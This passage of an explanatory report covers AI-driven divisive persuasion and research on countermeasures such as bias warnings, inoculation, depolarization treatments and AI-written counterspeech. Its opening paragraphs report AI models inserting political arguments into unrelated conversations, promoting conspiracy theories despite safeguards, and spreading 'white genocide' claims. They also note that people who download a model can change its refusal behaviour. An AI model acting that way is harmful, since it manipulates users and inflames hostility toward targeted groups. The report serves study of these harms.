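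The persuasion experiments described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, are a rough test of which requests models will carry out. Models from four leading companies produced arguments against lower college fees for illegal immigrants, and an AI assistant inserted political arguments into unrelated conversations. GPT-4o presented Latin American immigrants to White Americans as a separate group, and it promoted conspiracy theories despite its standard safeguards.

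GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. None of these experiments tested requests for open contempt, so they don't show how often a model would refuse to write it. But divisive content can also be calm and polite, and refusals seem to offer little protection against content like that.

Monitoring and bans work only while a company runs the model itself. Once people download a model, the developer can't see their requests, ban them or recall the copy. The downloaded model includes its refusal training, but whoever holds the copy can change how it behaves. An operator who leaves hosted services may lose little persuasive power, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small downloadable model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Hosted safeguards still have some value, because running a model takes hardware and skill that many would-be agitators lack.

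These measures also don't restrain the company that runs the model. Grok's messages about "white genocide" in South Africa came from xAI's own service, and no outside operator needed an account.

### True facts and warnings of bias

Some developers tell their models to be truthful. This helps against invented stories, and an instruction to use only accurate claims made GPT-4o much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But it doesn't stop a model from choosing only the true facts that support one conclusion.

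An experiment on trust in AI shows that a selection of true facts can make people more suspicious. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tried to make Americans suspect ChatGPT of bias against their own party, using only true information. Republicans in one group read that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and saw a photograph of the two men together. Members of both parties became more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

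The experiment mainly tested whether such warnings make people harder to persuade. Each of the 2,144 participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Some participants first read a warning, and the rest read nothing. They all then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1, which argued for the economists' view and was instructed not to deceive.

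Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read about Altman as well as a claim that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, it fell by 0.86 points. The warning therefore removed

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 ≈ 28%

of the effect, with a 95% interval from 16% to 40%. A shorter warning that mentioned only the training data removed 23%. The share of people who gave up their mistaken belief altogether was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. A general notice that AI can be biased, with no mention of a party, made no detectable difference.

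Warned participants didn't stop paying attention. Those who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more.

Such warnings have two serious faults as a defence against divisive AI. They weaken useful corrections, the only kind of persuasion DiGiuseppe and Robison tested. The stronger warning also slightly lowered people's trust in AI chatbots generally and made them less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. An agitator could exploit this by telling followers that any AI that contradicts a rumour works for the other side. Trump already calls AI "woke", and Republicans who had read no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

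The other fault is that the warnings described the AI as leaning toward the other party, whereas a divisive chatbot would probably present itself as an ally. No one in the experiment was warned that the AI was flattering their own party, and people may well dismiss that kind of warning.

### Learning to recognise manipulation

Inoculation means warning people about a manipulation technique before they encounter it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. People see a weakened version of a misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it, which should prepare them for the full-strength version. Modern versions often use short videos or games to teach people to recognise general techniques, such as blaming one group for everything or presenting only two choices. Teaching general techniques suits defence against AI, which can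 produce new false claims faster than anyone can rebut them individually.

Researchers commonly test inoculation by showing people a mixture of manipulative and honest posts and asking which are manipulative. The results need careful reading. Suppose that people call 60% of manipulative posts and 30% of honest ones manipulative before the lesson, and 75% and 45% after it. They catch more manipulation, but the difference between the two rates is

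60 − 30 = 30 points before, and 75 − 45 = 30 points after.

They haven't become better at telling the posts apart. They have become more suspicious of everything, including accurate reporting about the group under attack.

People can get better at recognising manipulation without becoming less hostile. Someone can notice that a post blames a minority for everything and decide that the minority deserves the blame. Similarly, labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive. Recognition should help most when people dislike a group partly because somebody has deceived them, as seems to be true of some believers in antisemitic conspiracy theories. To test directly whether inoculation protects against hatred, researchers would have to show hostile posts to people with and without the lesson, then ask how warmly they feel toward the targeted group.

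### Twenty-five ways to reduce hostility

One message close to inoculation did reduce hostility. It told Americans that news media create polarization to attract a larger audience, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of it. Dislike of the other party fell by 10.2 points on a 100-point scale. But the message combined a warning about the media with an appeal to a shared identity, so it isn't clear which of the two reduced the dislike.

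That message was one of the treatments in an experiment by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. The team collected 252 ideas from academics and campaigners and tested the 25 that looked most promising on 32,059 Americans. Testing them all at once, with the same questions and control groups, allowed a fair comparison.

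Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced dislike of the other party, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5.0 points. The beer commercial mentioned near the beginning reduced dislike the most, by 10.5 points. A reminder of shared American identity and a set of sympathetic personal stories each reduced it by about 9 points. Telling people how much the parties agree on policy reduced it by only about 3.

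Participants also divided 50 cents with a stranger from the other party. The control group gave away 17.6 cents on average, and the treatments raised that average by 2.2 cents.

Support for political violence was much harder to change. Only five treatments reduced it, by 2.8 points at most. The most effective was a video in which Democrats and Republicans learned that the other side was less extreme, and dehumanized them less, than they had thought. Joint statements by politicians from both parties also reduced it. Treatments that reduced dislike more did not tend to reduce support for violence more (the correlation was −0.02), although academics had forecast a clear link.

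Some treatments did harm. The "exhausted majority" message increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. A video about the collapse of democracy in other countries reduced support for such practices but increased support for violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. The video included scenes of the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which many Republicans regard as a legitimate protest. Anyone planning to show a message to millions of people should therefore test its effects on support for violence and undemocratic practices as well as on dislike.

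About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again to see whether the effects of ten treatments that had reduced dislike had lasted. Six still had a significant effect, and on average 32% of the original reduction remained. If the beer commercial's effect faded at that rate, its 10.5-point reduction would have shrunk to about 3.4 points.

Later reviews are less encouraging. In *Why Depolarization is Hard*, a quarter of the average improvement remained after one week, according to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*. Voelkel's figure may be higher because the ten retested treatments included the seven strongest. *Barriers to Bridging Divides in the Real World*, a review of such research, adds that treatments often become less effective outside controlled experiments.

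Sean Westwood, who led the work at Dartmouth, argues in the university's 2025 announcement that individual efforts will keep failing while politics and the media "reward outrage with votes and viewership". That is a plausible explanation for why the effects fade, but the experiments don't test it. People might return to their old feelings even if politics and the media stopped rewarding outrage.

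A treatment also needs an audience, just as a campaign does. If 10% of a population watched the beer commercial, average dislike would fall by about one point the next day and by

0.10 × 10.5 × 0.32 ≈ 0.3 points

after two weeks. That is about the size of the immediate cooling in the earlier estimate of a hostile campaign. But the people who chose to watch would probably not be the ones the campaign had reached.

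### Messages to people who post hate

Another approach is to send messages directly to the people who spread hostility. Most research on reducing hostility comes from rich democracies, and Cruz, Larreguy and Tiburcio (2025), in *Political Polarisation*, stress the need to adapt it to low- and middle-income countries. The largest trial of messages to people who spread hate took place in one such country, Nigeria. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, chose 73,136 X users who had posted, shared or liked hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. For 20 weeks, they used paid advertisements to show half of these users short, friendly videos by Nigerian celebrities.

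Users assigned to the videos posted or shared 2.5% less hate than the control group. Fewer than half of them received an advertisement, so the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5%. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the following four months, which is unusually long. But these users also posted 4.6% less overall. The videos may have made them use X less without making them less hateful, and the researchers didn't ask how they felt about other ethnic groups.

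Counterspeech is a direct reply to a hateful post that asks the author to reconsider. Writing it is slow and often unpleasant, so AI could help. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 AI-written replies under Polish tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. Among tweets with at least ten views, engagement fell by more than 20%. This suggests replies can limit how far a hateful post spreads, though it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's attitude.

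A later experiment on X, *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024), had a worse result. It covered 2,664 users who had posted something hateful. About 2,130 of them received one reply each, and the rest received none. Some replies were stock messages, and others were written by Llama 3 to fit the post. Half of each kind appealed to empathy, and half warned that hateful posts could have consequences for the person who wrote them.

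| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | +3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | +3.0% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | +1.9% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | +9.7% |
| AI-written, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | +4.5% |

The stock warning worked best, reducing hateful posts by about one per person compared with no reply. The AI-written warning had no such effect. The evidence that AI backfired is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because most of it comes from comparing AI-written replies with stock messages. Compared with no reply, the only significant harm was that fewer people deleted their post after an AI-written appeal to empathy. The stock appeal to empathy did about as badly, so the problem may be the appeal and not the AI. Bär and colleagues also made 18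 main comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance, and none of their results passed the usual threshold for significance by much.

Tailoring may work better when the AI has the right information. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, had versions of Llama 2 reply to toxic comments on Reddit and asked nearly 4,800 people to rate the replies. When the unaltered model could see the preceding messages and the commenter's earlier comments, raters found its replies more suitable than generic ones and more likely to persuade the commenter. Four versions with extra training did worse than the generic replies, and 13% of one version's replies were toxic.

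But the raters were onlookers guessing how someone else would react, and they often disagreed with each other. An onlooker may admire a reply that would infuriate the person it addresses. Llama 2 is also old, and current models would probably write better replies. bidt's *The role of AI in counterspeech* warns that people may find AI-written replies impersonal or manipulative, which better writing might not fix. It also warns that hostile groups could use AI to target the people who write counterspeech.

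An AI has more time in a private conversation than in a single public reply. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people whose toxic comments had been removed to talk with a chatbot. About 12% agreed, or 893 people, and none were paid. When the chatbot opened with general questions about online behaviour, 34% of the conversations contained some self-reflection, and several people thanked it for its advice.

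However, Foote and colleagues found no significant difference over four weeks between these people and a control group in how toxic their comments were or how often moderators removed them. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model might do better. But participants who had been more toxic beforehand were also more likely to be hostile to the chatbot. Similarly, the Nigerian videos had no significant effect on the more hateful half of users.

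Reducing the audience of such people may be easier than changing them. Jahani and colleagues looked at 400 accounts outside their experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. Accounts received fewer hateful reposts when more of their audience had been assigned to the videos. The researchers calculate that the campaign roughly halved hateful reposts of these accounts. This is hard to reconcile with the 2.6% fall in hateful reposts among the people assigned to the videos, so another trial needs to confirm the size of the effect.
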